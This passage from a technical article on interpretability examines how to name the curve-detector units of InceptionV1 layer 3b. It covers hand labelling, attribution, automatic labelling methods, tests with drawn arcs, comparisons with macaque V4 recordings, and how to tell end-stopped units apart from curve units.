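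By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the expected activation of 3b:379. The researchers suggest that the other 45% comes from labelling errors and from noisy images that make the unit misfire.

Expected value assumes that a response of 20 matters twenty times as much as a response of 1, but later layers needn't use the unit this way. The pooling step between 3b and 4a favours strong responses further, since it keeps only the largest nearby one. The ablations in ResNet-50 suggest that strong responses deserve less weight, since a unit's effect there was spread more evenly over the photographs. How much strong responses matter for 3b:379 remains unsettled, because the proportional weighting is an assumption, and the ablations come from another network and rank whole images instead of positions.

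### How far to trust the 55%

The labeller was one of the people proposing that 3b:379 detects curves. The activations were hidden, so he couldn't match his labels to them, but he knew the hypothesis and judged each image against the unit's optimised image. He also reported that looking at hundreds of curves gave him afterimages, so he could no longer tell whether a faint curve was really in the picture. No second person labelled the set, so nobody knows how consistent the labels are. The study covers only one unit because the labelling was laborious. The other nine may be just as selective, but no equivalent figure exists for them.

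Overlooking faint curves would make the 55% figure too low, and counting too many shapes as imperfect curves would make it too high.

More labellers would help, and Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, worked out how much. They found that paid online raters mislabelled about 13% of images even for plain concepts such as lizards. If a concept appears in 1% of images and errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it is really present after one rater says yes:

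0.87 × 0.01 / (0.87 × 0.01 + 0.13 × 0.99) ≈ 6%

The chance rises to 31% if two raters both say yes, and to 75% if three do. A study of curves would probably need more than three raters, because faint arcs are harder to judge than lizards and raters who share an illusion will not make independent errors.

The same researchers needed about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling by showing raters mainly the images that would affect the score most, then correcting for having over-sampled them. Their best version relies on a model that estimates in advance whether each image contains the concept, and that model may work poorly for an arc of one orientation. A simpler version chooses images by the square of the unit's normalised activation. It did less well but still much better than uniform sampling, and a study of curve units could adopt it directly.

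### Separating "clock" from "curve" by attribution

Labelled crops can show that curves accompany strong responses, but not that the curves produce them. Attribution can help to show this. Since the pre-activation is a weighted sum, each product

w(c, d) · x(c, p + d)

is exactly the amount that channel c of the layer below, at one place, adds to the response or takes away from it.

Suppose a crop shows the upper edge of a clock and the products sum to 300, with 280 coming from curve and line units along the rim and 20 from units over the numerals. The rim then accounts for most of the response, so "curve" is the better label. If 280 came from the units over the numerals instead, the label would have to mention the numerals.

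To display thousands of such products, the researchers optimised an image to excite the units of 3a in proportion to the size of each product, and overlaid it on the crop in transparent grey. They used absolute values so that features inhibiting the unit would also appear. For 3b:379, the overlays highlighted the curves in the images. They also showed faint curves in many crops the labeller had classed as unrelated, so the researchers called the unit a superhuman curve detector in such cases.

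That last claim needs an independent check. The unit's largest weights lie along an arc, so multiplying by them will tend to bring out an arc even in a noisy texture. A new labeller could examine the disputed crops, mixed with similar crops that did not activate the unit, and see whether the faint curves are more common in the disputed ones.

For units in the 5×5 branch, the products are exact only for the 32 compressed channels, because a ReLU lies between these channels and 3a. For a single photograph, though, that ReLU passes some compressed responses unchanged and blocks the rest, so tracing only the ones it passed gives an exact division among the channels of 3a, apart from constant terms.

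Clocks may still activate curve units slightly more than plain arcs do, because these units weakly prefer curves with short perpendicular lines, known as combing. One proposed explanation is that many curves in the modern world have such lines, such as spoked wheels and clocks with minute marks. If minute marks add to the response, clocks will be over-represented among the top images of a unit that detects curves in general.

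Attribution also depends on knowing what the units in the layer below detect. We can conclude that a curve excited 3b:379 only if we know that the contributing units in 3a detect curves and lines.

### Choosing a name

A unit's name should describe what the images share at every activation strength, with more weight given to the responses that contribute most. A unit should be named after an object only if other things of the same shape don't excite it. Unit 3b:379 responds to arcs that aren't part of clocks, so by this rule it is a curve detector. The name should also include an orientation, because "curve" alone would not distinguish the ten units from one another.

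Several other shape units produce top images that look similar at first.

| Name | What the images share | How it differs from a curve detector |
|---|---|---|
| circle detector | a whole ring or disc | turning the photograph makes little difference |
| spiral detector | a contour that tightens as it winds | a single arc excites it only partly |
| angle detector | two straight sides that meet | rounding off the corner lowers the response |
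| boundary detector | a transition between two objects or surfaces | a change of colour or texture excites it even along a straight edge |

In 3b, boundary detectors are the easiest units to confuse with curve detectors. They combine several cues, including a change from fine to coarse texture, and mostly don't depend on which side has the finer texture. Many object boundaries are curved, so the top images may all contain arcs. Images that activate the unit more weakly are more useful here because they are more likely to include straight boundaries.

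Unit 4a:406, which responds to the rims of cups and pans, is harder to name. It responds at two extra angles, which looks like a fault if the unit detects curves but would make sense if it detects tilted circles. A tilted circle appears as an ellipse, with flat arcs at the top and bottom and tight bends at the sides, and a unit that detects the whole shape might well respond to more than one part of the outline.

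The researchers who examined 4a:406 preferred to call it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. Its position in the network supports this reading, because 4a is the first layer to represent three-dimensional form, and many of the layer's curve units lie in a branch that seems to specialise in it. But photographs of kitchens alone cannot show which label is right. If the unit detects arcs, an arched bridge should excite it about as much as a pan does. If it detects tilted circles, a coin or a drum seen from an angle should excite it, but the bridge should not. If it detects crockery, neither the bridge nor the coin should excite it. If the results fall between these cases, the most accurate label is a list of what excites the unit and by how much.

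### Network Dissection

Labelling by hand is too slow for thousands of units, and researchers have tried to automate it since at least 2017. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, matched units to the concepts in a large collection of annotated images called Broden. For each unit they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They enlarged the unit's activation map to the size of the image, marked the area above that level, and compared it with the area annotated for each concept:

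IoU = (area in both) / (area in either)

summed over the images. The concept with the highest score became the unit's label, and the unit counted as a detector if the score exceeded 0.04.

Each step of this procedure is a poor fit for curve units. Broden has scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, but no category for shapes. It also merges labels that differ only in position, such as "left" and "top", so it could not separate two units with opposite orientations. The threshold keeps only the top 0.5% of activations, which excludes about 95% of the firings of a curve unit that fires in 11% of cases. The 0.04 cutoff is so low that a unit that marked 5% of the area of every clock, and nothing else, would pass as a clock detector.

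Bau and colleagues warned that the method can only be as good as the dataset, and their own tests showed this limit in early layers. They asked raters whether the labels described the units of an AlexNet trained on scenes, considering only units that people could interpret. Raters accepted 37% of the method's labels in the first layer and 71% in the fifth, compared with 82% and 91% of the labels written by people. The method labelled one unit in the fourth layer "crosswalk", where a person had written "horizontal lines".

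Layer 3b of InceptionV1 shows the same pattern. Units whose images suggest that they detect curves or boundaries often match some object only weakly, and such an early layer is unlikely to detect that object. The best match for unit 3b:372 is a cat, though the unit appears to detect whiskers that point left. The method located the right part of the image but had no label for the feature there.

### Labels from multimodal models

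Language models that accept images can label a unit with any phrase, including "an arc that bulges upwards", rather than choosing from a fixed vocabulary. Many labelling procedures still show the model only the images that activate the unit most strongly. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used GPT-5.5 to label the features of sparse autoencoders trained on two image classifiers. Their prompt shows a grid of whole images without marking where the feature responded. The answers in its three worked examples are "white and brown dogs", "vibrant yellow and orange colors" and "spiders on a spider web". Given nine photographs of clocks in this format, a model would be unlikely to answer "curve". The labels may be good enough for describing why an image looks unusual to a classifier, which was the study's purpose,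 but the study does not test whether they name shapes correctly.

An automatic labeller describes a unit better when it can see where in each image the unit responded. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), a labeller saw the five strongest samples for each feature, and a second step checked whether its description picked out new samples. Adding heat maps of the feature's response typically raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, by about 0.2 in early results.

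But heat maps do not remove the problem. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, found that labels often named an animal when the feature responded to the background, such as the branches around a bird. They examined the 300 features on which their two labelling methods differed most. With heat maps, over 40% of the labels made from top images had this fault. When the researchers hid everything outside the active region, the rate fell to 6–8%. These rates describe the worst cases and not features in general, but they suggest that a labeller of curve units should see only the active region.

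Their other method uses a blank white image instead of photographs. They added a feature's direction to a vision encoder's activations while it processed the blank image, then prompted the attached language model to describe the image. This avoided the confusion with animals and brought out more low-level features, such as repeating patterns. The labels were less accurate than those from top images, and combining the two methods worked best. The method requires a language model connected to the vision encoder, and InceptionV1 doesn't have one. Because the method adds the feature at every position, a curve feature might be described as a texture of arcs instead of a single arc.

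Evidence on geometric labels in particular comes from neuroscience. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons in macaque visual areas V1 and V4, using networks trained to predict each neuron's responses. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a detailed caption for each of the 15 images that drove a neuron most. If the neuron had enough baseline activity to suppress, Gemini also captioned the 15 images that drove it least. It then summarised what the captions had in common. To test the summary, the researchers generated new images from it and predicted the neuron's response to them.

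In both areas, the best such image scored above the 95th percentile of responses to natural images for 96.1% of neurons, compared with 8% to 9% when the researchers started from random images. The summaries mentioned oriented edges in V1 and curvature in V4, as decades of earlier experiments would predict, but they often failed to give the correct position, size or orientation. To compensate, the researchers searched over shifts, scalings and rotations of each generated image before recording the response. A summary that gave a curve the wrong orientation could therefore still pass, so such a test would be a poor check on labels for units that differ only in orientation.

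Other work suggests why orientation is difficult. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested vision-language models on handwriting, sketches and other images with varying amounts of familiar meaning. Rotation was consistently the hardest transformation, and the models did much worse on unfamiliar scripts than on Latin letters. In *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), a simple classifier could read curvature from a model's vision features with 96% accuracy, although the model did poorly when it had to report geometry in words. That study used textured surfaces, not contours, but it places the loss of information between the vision features and the verbal answer. A labelling model's vision features may therefore encode an arc even when its label mentions only the object, such as a clock.

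When Oikarinen and colleagues compared popular labelling methods on two vision models, the best overall was a weighted list of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", fitted to a unit's activations over all images. It outperformed recent labels written by language models, so using a more capable language model doesn't necessarily produce better labels. A weighted list suits a curve unit because it can give a positive weight to arcs of one orientation and a negative weight to opposing arcs. But the method needs labels for those arcs, which standard image collections don't provide.

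None of these studies scored automatic labels on units whose preferred curve was already known. The ten units of 3b would make a good test. A label could earn one point for naming a curve and another for giving its orientation to within, say, 20 degrees. Until someone runs this test, an automatic label such as "clock", "wheel" or "arch" is best treated as a reason to look for a curve.

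## Testing the label with drawn curves, angles and lines

Systematic tests of a curve unit use drawings because clear curves are rare in ImageNet and photographs aren't labelled with the radius and orientation of their contours. Neuroscientists have long tested cells in the visual cortex with drawn shapes, and the researchers who hand-labelled photographs for unit 3b:379 based their drawings on that work.

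### Drawing the arcs

Each stimulus is an arc of radius r, orientation θ and length L, with its midpoint at the centre p of the unit's receptive field. Its points are

x(t) = p + r · [(cos(θ + t), sin(θ + t)) − (cos θ, sin θ)]

where t runs from −L/2r to L/2r radians. At t = 0 the bracket is zero, so the midpoint stays at p for every radius and orientation. If the centre of the circle were at p instead, an arc of radius 60 would lie 60 pixels away, outside a receptive field at most 91 pixels wide. Most image software counts rows downwards, so the second coordinate needs a change of sign, or every arch will come out as a U.

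Orientation can increase in equal steps around the circle. For radius, equal steps of curvature (1/radius) work better, because increasing the radius from 30 to 60 pixels changes the curvature about 33 times as much as increasing it from 230 to 260. A grid of 72 orientations and 20 curvatures needs 1,440 drawings.

For each drawing, the researcher records the unit's pre-activation at the grid position centred on p. Taking the largest response anywhere on the grid would make the unit look too tolerant, since some other position might suit the arc better. The last step is to convert the pre-activation a into standard deviations:

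z = (a − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's responses to natural images. For 3b:379, μ is about −200. If σ were 150, a pre-activation of 1,600 would be 12 standard deviations above the mean. This scale allows comparison between units whose raw responses differ in size, and Gorton used it to show how unusual the responses to drawn curves are.

### Controls

A strong response to a white arc on black could have several causes besides its curvature. Each control changes one of them.

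| What to vary | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| line width | a unit that needs two parallel edges a certain distance apart |
| contrast, including dark on light | a preference for bright marks, or for one side being brighter |
| fill: an outline or a solid shape | a unit that responds only to thin lines |
| colour of line and background | a colour preference |
| position, a few pixels at a time | one sensitive spot that any mark would excite |
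| total ink, the number of marked pixels | a response that grows with the amount of light |
| the network, with random weights in place of learned ones | tuning that training did not produce |

Fixing the arc length L controls for total ink, which is easy to overlook. If every arc instead covered 90 degrees of its circle, an arc of radius 240 would be four times as long as one of radius 60 and would contain about four times as much ink. A half turn gives an even cleaner comparison, because an arch and the U made by turning it have the same length, width, curvature and ink. If a unit responds strongly to one and not to the other, the amount of ink cannot be the reason.

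Arcs of fixed length also have ends inside the receptive field, which might excite or inhibit the unit, so length needs its own test.

### Responses of the curve units in 3b

Simple drawings raised the curve units' responses to as much as 24 standard deviations above their average for the dataset. The drawings that excited the units most had about the same orientation and curvature as the units' optimised images. This is good evidence that the units respond to curves themselves, because the drawings contain no clocks, fur or other things likely to appear with curves.

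The figure of 24 is less extreme than it would be in a normal distribution, where such a response would essentially never occur. Positive responses of 3b:379 roughly follow an exponential distribution, which has a much longer tail. In a fully exponential distribution, about one response in 70 billion would be that large. The ImageNet training photographs give the unit about a billion positions, so the strongest drawings may still produce larger responses than any training photograph did. A unit could in principle behave differently at such extremes. Repeating the map with faint lines, which keep the responses within the range that photographs produce, would check for this.

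The units responded to curves with a wide range of radii. Filling the shapes or changing which colours were used made little difference, as the photographs had suggested. However, the units still respond more strongly when there is some change of colour across the curve.

The curve units also responded to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations, but more weakly than to curves. An arc gets closer to a straight line as its radius grows, so a unit that responds to arcs of many different radii would be expected to respond somewhat to straight edges.

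### Why the response map is a triangle

The researchers plotted the results with orientation on one axis, curvature on the other, and colour showing the strength of the response. The region of strong response is roughly a triangle, narrow where the arcs are almost straight and wider where they are more curved.

The shape follows from geometry, because an arc of length L and radius r turns through L/r radians. A tight arc therefore contains a wider range of orientations than a gentle one of the same length. The table gives the figures for a 60-pixel arc. The last column is for a hypothetical unit that responds whenever some part of the arc is within 10 degrees of the unit's preferred orientation.

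| Radius, in pixels | Turn of the arc | Depth of the bulge, in pixels | Range of arc orientations that excite the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 115° | 13.8 | 135° |
| 60 | 57° | 7.3 | 77° |
| 120 | 29° | 3.7 | 49° |
| 240 | 14° | 1.9 | 34° |
| straight line | 0° | 0 | 20° |

Real responses follow the same trend but fall off gradually. When the arc of radius 60 has turned by 29 degrees, the part with the preferred orientation is at one end, about 30 pixels from the centre of the receptive field, where it fits the unit's weights less well.

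A unit's orientation tuning therefore has no single width. The unit appears much less selective when measured with arcs of radius 30 than with arcs of radius 240, so a stated width should always come with the radius and length of the arcs. The tolerance of radius is also less surprising given the third column, which shows that at a radius of 240 pixels the arc departs from a straight line by less than 2 pixels.

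### Thin streaks in the map

Thin streaks of stronger and weaker response run through the triangle, so two drawings that look the same to a person can produce responses several standard deviations apart. Turning a 60-pixel arc by 1 degree moves its ends by only about half a pixel.

The researchers concluded that curve detectors are fragile, and they saw the same fragility in other families of units, as early as the edge detectors of conv2d1. Their maps varied only two properties, but an image can change in many thousands of ways. They therefore suspected that other small changes would have worse effects, a possibility that connects the curve units with adversarial examples.

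Some of the streaking might come from the drawings. A line drawn without smoothing changes in whole-pixel jumps as it turns, and the network's strides can amplify the effect of these jumps. Drawing smooth-edged lines and averaging over several copies, each shifted by a fraction of a pixel, would show how much streaking remains. Averaging also gives a better estimate of the unit's preference, since a coarse grid might sample a bright streak at one orientation and a dark one at the next.

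Strong responses still fall inside the triangle, so the streaks don't undermine the label. But because of the streaks, a single weak response is poor evidence that no curve is present.

### Angles that turn into curves

The units respond to curves of many radii and a little to edges, so they might respond to any shape with the right orientation. Angles are a good test because they bulge in a definite direction, as curves do, but have straight sides.

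Suppose an angle points in direction θ and the contour turns by δ at the corner. Its two sides then face the directions θ − δ/2 and θ + δ/2. If a unit prefers orientation θ₀ and responds to any straight side that faces that way, it should respond to the angle when θ is θ₀ − δ/2 or θ₀ + δ/2. Its responses on the map should form two bands that move apart as the angle becomes sharper.

The curve units produced this pattern. In each band, one side of the angle lined up with the tangent of the preferred curve. Responses were strongest where the bands meet, where the angle looks most like that curve. A weaker pair of bands appeared when the angle faced the other way.

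Shallow angles are almost useless for testing whether a unit detects corners or curves. An angle that bends by 29 degrees can stay within 2 pixels of a 60-pixel arc with a 60-pixel radius, so any unit that detects the arc should also respond to the angle.

The more informative test used a series of shapes that began as angles and became rounder in steps. At each step the strongest response increased, and the gap between the bands filled in until the map was a triangle. A corner detector would have responded less as the corner disappeared, and a unit that needed only a side at the right orientation should not have responded more. The result therefore favours "curve" over both labels. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't draw every possible shape, so the result doesn't rule out responses to shapes they didn't test.

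### Rotating photographs

Drawings have none of the texture and clutter of natural images. The joint tuning test puts these back while keeping some control over orientation. The researcher takes photographs that excite one curve unit, rotates them through a full circle, and records the responses of all ten units at every angle. The tuning curve of unit j is

f_j(φ) = the average over images I of z_j(R(φ) I)

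where R(φ) rotates an image by φ about the centre of the receptive field. It's best to rotate the whole photograph before cropping it, so that no blank corners enter the receptive field. Rotation also blurs fine detail slightly at most angles, but not at multiples of 90 degrees, so a unit that responds to sharp detail could show false peaks there.

Each unit's response in 3b had a single, roughly Gaussian peak around its preferred orientation, and as one unit's response faded, another's grew. The same photographs excited different units at different angles, so a shared contour explains the responses much better than ten separate kinds of object would.

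Ten units spread over 360 degrees are 36 degrees apart on average. Whether they cover every orientation also depends on the width of the bumps. If each bump were a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 18 degrees, a curve halfway between two neighbouring units would excite both to 61% of their maximum. If the two units were 72 degrees apart, the figure would fall to 14%. The actual spacing is uneven and leaves some gaps.

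### Reading a radial tuning curve

Orientation is circular, so a graph with a straight axis splits a peak at 0 degrees into two halves at opposite edges. A radial tuning curve avoids this split. Direction from the centre of the plot shows the orientation of the stimulus, and distance from the centre shows the response in standard deviations. Each unit has its own closed outline, so a single plot can show the whole family.

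Suppose a unit's response peaks at 12 for arcs that bulge upwards and falls to 6 when they turn 20 degrees either way. On a polar plot, its outline is a petal that points up and is 40 degrees wide at half its length. A circle around the centre would mean that orientation makes no difference, as for a circle detector. A second petal on the opposite side would mean that the unit also responds to arcs that bulge downwards. When the whole family is plotted together, a sector without petals is a gap in its coverage.

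These plots can mislead in two ways. Doubling a response doubles the length of a petal but quadruples its area, so strong units look more dominant than they are. The plots also have no natural place for negative values, so they usually hide inhibition. This matters for curve units because inhibition by opposing arcs is part of the evidence for the label.

### The experiments in monkeys

Much of this method comes from studies of V4, an area midway along the pathway that processes shape in the primate brain. Cells in V1, at the start of the pathway, respond to local features such as edges, while cells in inferotemporal cortex, at the end, often respond to complex objects such as faces. *Neural basis of shape representation in the primate brain* (Pasupathy, 2006) describes how Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor tested whether V4 cells represent features of intermediate complexity, such as curves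 and angles.

In their first experiment, published in 1999, they recorded from 152 V4 cells in monkeys. The stimuli were 156 isolated contours: angles and curves pointing in eight directions, at three degrees of sharpness, along with straight edges and lines. Each angle and curve appeared as a solid projection, an outline and an indentation. About a third of the cells had a single clear peak in their responses, for contours of a particular direction and sharpness.

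The design ruled out several simpler explanations. Straight lines with the same orientation as the sides of a preferred angle usually excited the cell less than the angle did. Cells also kept their preferences across the solid, outlined and indented versions, which differ greatly in contrast and fine detail. One cell's responses, however, could be explained by orientation. It responded to many different angles and curves, but nearly all of them contained an edge at about 75 degrees, which was also its preferred orientation for a plain bar. A curve unit in a network needs to show responses that a single edge orientation can't explain.

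Not all of the tuned cells would count as curve detectors, since some preferred smooth curves, others preferred sharp angles, and many responded equally to both. To test cells in V2, an earlier area, Ito and Komatsu (2004, *Representation of Angles Embedded within Contour Stimuli in Area V2*) built angles from pairs of straight lines that ran from the centre of the receptive field past its edge, so the only line ends inside the field were where the lines met. Pasupathy notes that V2 cells selective for angles responded about as much to one or both of the component lines as to the whole angle, unlike her V4 cells.

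In the second experiment, Pasupathy and Connor (2001), in *Shape Representation in Area V4*, asked whether the same tuning explains responses to whole shapes. They combined convex and concave pieces into 366 closed shapes and showed them to 109 cells. To predict a cell's response R to a shape, they described each piece j of its outline by its curvature c_j and its angular position a_j around the shape's centre, and fitted

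R = k · max over j of exp(−(c_j − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) · exp(−(a_j − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²)

Here μ_c and μ_a are the preferred curvature and position, σ_c and σ_a set how quickly the response falls away from them, and k scales the response. The prediction depends only on the best-matching piece of the shape.

The median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.46, which corresponds to about 21% of the variance. Including the curvature of the two adjoining pieces raised it to 0.57. Most alternatives based on edge orientation or the shape's long axis had median correlations below 0.3. When the researchers fitted the larger model to two thirds of the shapes and tested it on the rest, the median correlation was 0.48.

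Curvature explains part of these cells' responses, and some of the remaining variance is noise, since most cells were tested with each shape only five times. Pasupathy and Connor isolated 409 cells, chose 222 that responded to curves, angles or other shapes in preliminary tests, and often passed over cells that seemed to respond only to the orientation of a bar. Because of this selection, the results don't show what share of all V4 cells are tuned to curvature.

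To rule out a single sensitive spot as the explanation, they moved shapes around the receptive fields of 33 cells. The shape with the preferred piece of boundary produced the strongest response in every cell. In a further test on 29 cells, the position of the preferred piece relative to the object's centre usually predicted the response better than the projection's offset from its axis. This is an important difference from 3b:379, whose label doesn't include position relative to an object's centre. Both can be called "curvature-tuned", but a V4 cell of this kind responds to something closer to "a sharp point at the lower left of an object".

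### The same shapes in AlexNet

In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) gave these shapes to AlexNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They counted 362 distinct shapes in the set and drew them in white on black, with the largest 32 pixels across. They tested 22,096 units, using only the unit at the central position of each convolutional channel, and compared the units' responses with recordings from V4.

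Many AlexNet units fitted the curvature model well. From the second convolutional layer upwards, median correlations were somewhat higher than the raw median for V4. This comparison is biased towards the network because its responses have no noise. After correcting for noise, Pospisil and colleagues found a higher median in V4 than in any layer of AlexNet.

The controls show how well a unit can fit the curvature model without learned tuning. For every unit, the fitting procedure tried 65,536 combinations of the four tuning parameters, enough that it might have fit noise. It evidently did not, because when the researchers shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99% of the correlations fell below 0.07, while 99% of the original correlations were above it. In an untrained network, however, about 14% of units had correlations above 0.5, which is higher than the raw median for V4 cells,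 although none reached the top of the trained network's range. A moderate fit to a curvature model is therefore weak evidence that training produced a curve detector.

Pospisil and colleagues also measured whether a unit keeps its preferences when the shapes move. Their score is

TI = Σ Cov(p_i, p_j) / Σ SD(p_i) · SD(p_j)

where p_i lists the responses to all the shapes at position i, and both sums run over pairs of different positions. A score of 1 means that the pattern of preferences is the same everywhere, and 0 means that the positions have nothing in common. Positions where the unit hardly responds count for little. Only the last four layers had medians that roughly matched or exceeded V4's. Scores were far lower in the untrained network, so the repeated filters and pooling steps don't produce this tolerance unless the weights are right.

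Unit 113 in the second layer shows why the position test matters. With the 362 drawn shapes centred, its responses had a correlation of about 0.77 with the curvature model, apparently because it preferred a sharp point at the upper left. When the shapes were moved 13 pixels to the left, the unit still responded at 87% of its maximum, but its preferences among the shapes had almost no relation to the earlier ones. Its responses to photographs showed that the curvature label was wrong. The unit responds to lines at one orientation, and the pointed shapes happened to contain long contours at that orientation in the right place.

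In the middle layers, the results from drawings and photographs agreed more often. One unit in the third layer responded to the lower edges of light objects, especially dogs' paws, and several units responded to whole circles. The researchers assumed they would have found more units that preferred dark objects if they had also drawn the shapes in black on white, which is a good reason to include reversed contrast as a control.

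Later studies have extended the comparison with the brain. Kalfas, Vinken and Vogels (2018), in *Representations of regular and irregular shapes by deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested AlexNet and two deeper networks on shapes that included irregular outlines with either curved or straight boundaries. Such outlines would also be useful for testing whether a curve unit still prefers curves when the shapes are irregular. *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells* (2023) compares a learned model that has an explicit curvature stage with HMAX, an older model that goes straight from oriented edges to shapes. The model with the curvature stage did slightly better on held-out data, with a median correlation with V4 cells of 0.60, compared with 0.57 for HMAX.

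Selectivity for shape may arise in both classifiers and monkeys' brains because it helps with recognition. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024) reports that, of 23 networks trained for different visual tasks, those that classify objects had the features that predicted V4 responses to natural images best. This is consistent with curve detectors appearing in a network that wasn't trained to find curves, but the result concerns whole sets of features and doesn't show that any one unit matches a V4 cell.

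Drawings can be especially misleading for late units, because shape may be only part of what drives them. In the second to fourth layers of AlexNet, the ten units per layer that most resembled curvature-tuned V4 cells responded about twice as strongly to the best photograph as to the best drawn shape. In the last layer, the ten most similar units responded more than eight times as strongly to the photograph. Drawings alone suggest that unit 271 in that layer responds most strongly to a slight concavity near the top of a shape. This unit is the network's output for "red wolf", and the concavity is probably the dip between the ears.

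## Telling line-ending units from curve units

Inhibition can make a line-ending unit look like a curve detector. Suppose horizontal lines excite a unit in the middle of its receptive field and inhibit it further out to the left and right. A long horizontal line crosses all three zones, so the inhibition cancels most of the excitation. A short line stays in the middle zone and excites the unit fully. An arc does nearly the same, because it bends away before reaching the outer zones. The unit would therefore respond more to drawn arcs than to long straight lines, as a curve detector does, even if its role in the network is to find places where lines stop.

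### Cells that prefer short lines

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells of this kind in the visual cortex of cats in 1965 and called them hypercomplex. *Receptive Fields and Functional Architecture of Monkey Striate Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1968) reported 53 of them among 272 cells in macaques. Extending a line past the activating part of the receptive field, at one end or both, sharply reduced the response, and a long enough line usually abolished it. Inhibition could be stronger at one end than the other, as in one cell that had a weak inhibitory zone above its activating region and a stronger one below. Hubel and Wiesel suspected that they had undercounted these cells, because they had not systematically varied line length in the early experiments.

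A preference for short lines is not enough to make something a line-ending unit, because a curve unit can have it too. The same preference occurs in more than one type of cell in the visual cortex. Hubel (1981), in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, explained that he and Wiesel had called cells with this preference "hypercomplex" because they placed them third in a hierarchy, after simple cells, which need a line in an exact position, and complex cells, which accept the line anywhere in the receptive field. Dreher then found cells that preferred short lines but otherwise resembled simple cells. Hubel came to prefer the term "end-stopped" for any cell with this preference, whether simple or complex, and thought that perhaps 10–20% of cells in the primary visual cortex of cats and monkeys had it.

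### How end-stopping could measure curvature

In 1987 Dobbins, Zucker and Cynader proposed that the brain could use end-stopped cells to calculate curvature. Their model subtracts the response of a long receptive field from that of a short one. In simplified form,

R = max(0, S − L)

where S and L are the responses of a short and a long field with the same centre and preferred orientation, each set to zero if negative.

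In an invented example, the short field covers 20 pixels along its axis, and its response rises by 2.5 for each pixel of line. The long field covers 80 pixels, and its response rises by 0.5 per pixel. Only the parts of a contour within 2 pixels of the axis count.

| Stimulus | Short field, S | Long field, L | Response, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight line through both fields | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| straight line, 20 pixels long | 50 | 10 | 40 |
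| long line that stops at the far edge of the short field | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| long arc with a radius of 60 pixels | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| straight line, 30 pixels long | 50 | 15 | 35 |

The arc fills the short field but stays close enough to the axis for only about 30 of the long field's 80 pixels. A gentler arc would stay close for longer, so more would be subtracted from its response. With these numbers, the response is 19 for a radius of 240 pixels, 35 for 60 and 40 for 26. It drops to 30 for a radius of 15, because an arc that tight no longer fills the short field. The model is tuned to curvature, and its preferred radius depends on the lengths of the fields.

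But the last two rows of the table are identical. The model cannot distinguish a long arc from a short straight line, and reversing the direction of the arc's bulge does not change the output either. Gheorghiu and Kingdom (2009) thought the confusion of arcs with lines made it unlikely that the brain uses end-stopped cells to represent curvature. They also cite 1990 work by Zetzsche and Barth showing that the model of Dobbins and colleagues cannot fully distinguish straight from curved contours, even with common non-linear steps added.

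In *On the Computational Neurobiology of Curve Detection*, Zucker, Dobbins and Iverson (1990) treated each end-stopped response as a provisional estimate of orientation and curvature, which neighbouring estimates then strengthen or weaken. Two estimates support each other if their tangents could lie on the same circle. In practice, two or three rounds of this comparison were enough. The ambiguity of a single cell is therefore less of a problem for their model of vision than for a researcher who wants to label a single unit.

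Rodríguez-Sánchez and Tsotsos (2012), in *The Roles of Endstopped and Curvature Tuned Computations in a Hierarchical Representation*, modeled cells that distinguish which way an arc bulges. Their basic model cell subtracts the responses of two inhibitory cells, one beyond each end, from the response of a central cell. Among arcs, small versions respond most to tight ones and large versions to gentle ones, but all versions respond maximally to a straight bar of the right length. To make the response depend on the direction of the bulge, they tilted the inhibitory cells in opposite ways, so that an arc bulging one way runs along them and its mirror image mostly misses them. A short straight line would still reach neither inhibitory cell, so it should excite this version too.

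Recordings from monkeys suggest that end-stopping and curvature tuning are linked but not identical. In six monkeys, end-stopped sites in V1, V4 and posterior inferotemporal cortex tended to prefer curved contours to straight ones. *Curvature domains in V4 of macaque monkey* cites an earlier study in which V4 cells with stronger end-stopping also had stronger curvature preferences. But its own maps of V4's surface show that the regions that prefer short gratings and those that prefer curved ones overlap by only about a third. End-stopping may contribute to curvature tuning in V4, but many sites seem to get that tuning in some other way.

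### Length tuning and the end-stopping index

To measure end-stopping, a researcher finds the unit's preferred orientation with short lines, centres a line on the receptive field, and lengthens it in small steps. The index is

E = (R_peak − R_long) / R_peak

where R_peak is the largest response at any length and R_long is the response to a line that runs right through the receptive field. If the response peaks at 40 and falls to 10, E is 30/40, or 0.75. An index of 0 means that lengthening the line never reduces the response, and an index of 1 means that a long line silences the unit.

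The ends of the long line must lie outside the receptive field, or the unit is still responding to a line with ends. For a unit in 3b, this can require a length of 91 pixels for a horizontal line and about 129 for a diagonal one.

The index also depends on where zero is. If a unit's pre-activation falls from 400 to 100, the index is 0.75. If the researcher first subtracts the unit's average of −200, as when converting responses to standard deviations, the values become 600 and 300 and the index drops to 0.5. It is safer to use the output after the ReLU, where zero always means that the unit contributes nothing to the next layer.

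Chance variation raises the index because R_peak is the largest of many responses. A unit that responds at about 30 to every length, give or take 5, could easily have a peak of 35 and an index of 0.14. This bias may be substantial, since the responses of curve units in 3b change by several standard deviations between nearly identical drawings. Averaging over small shifts of the line reduces the bias, and measuring the index in an untrained network shows how large it is from the architecture alone, without learning.

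### Tests that separate the two labels

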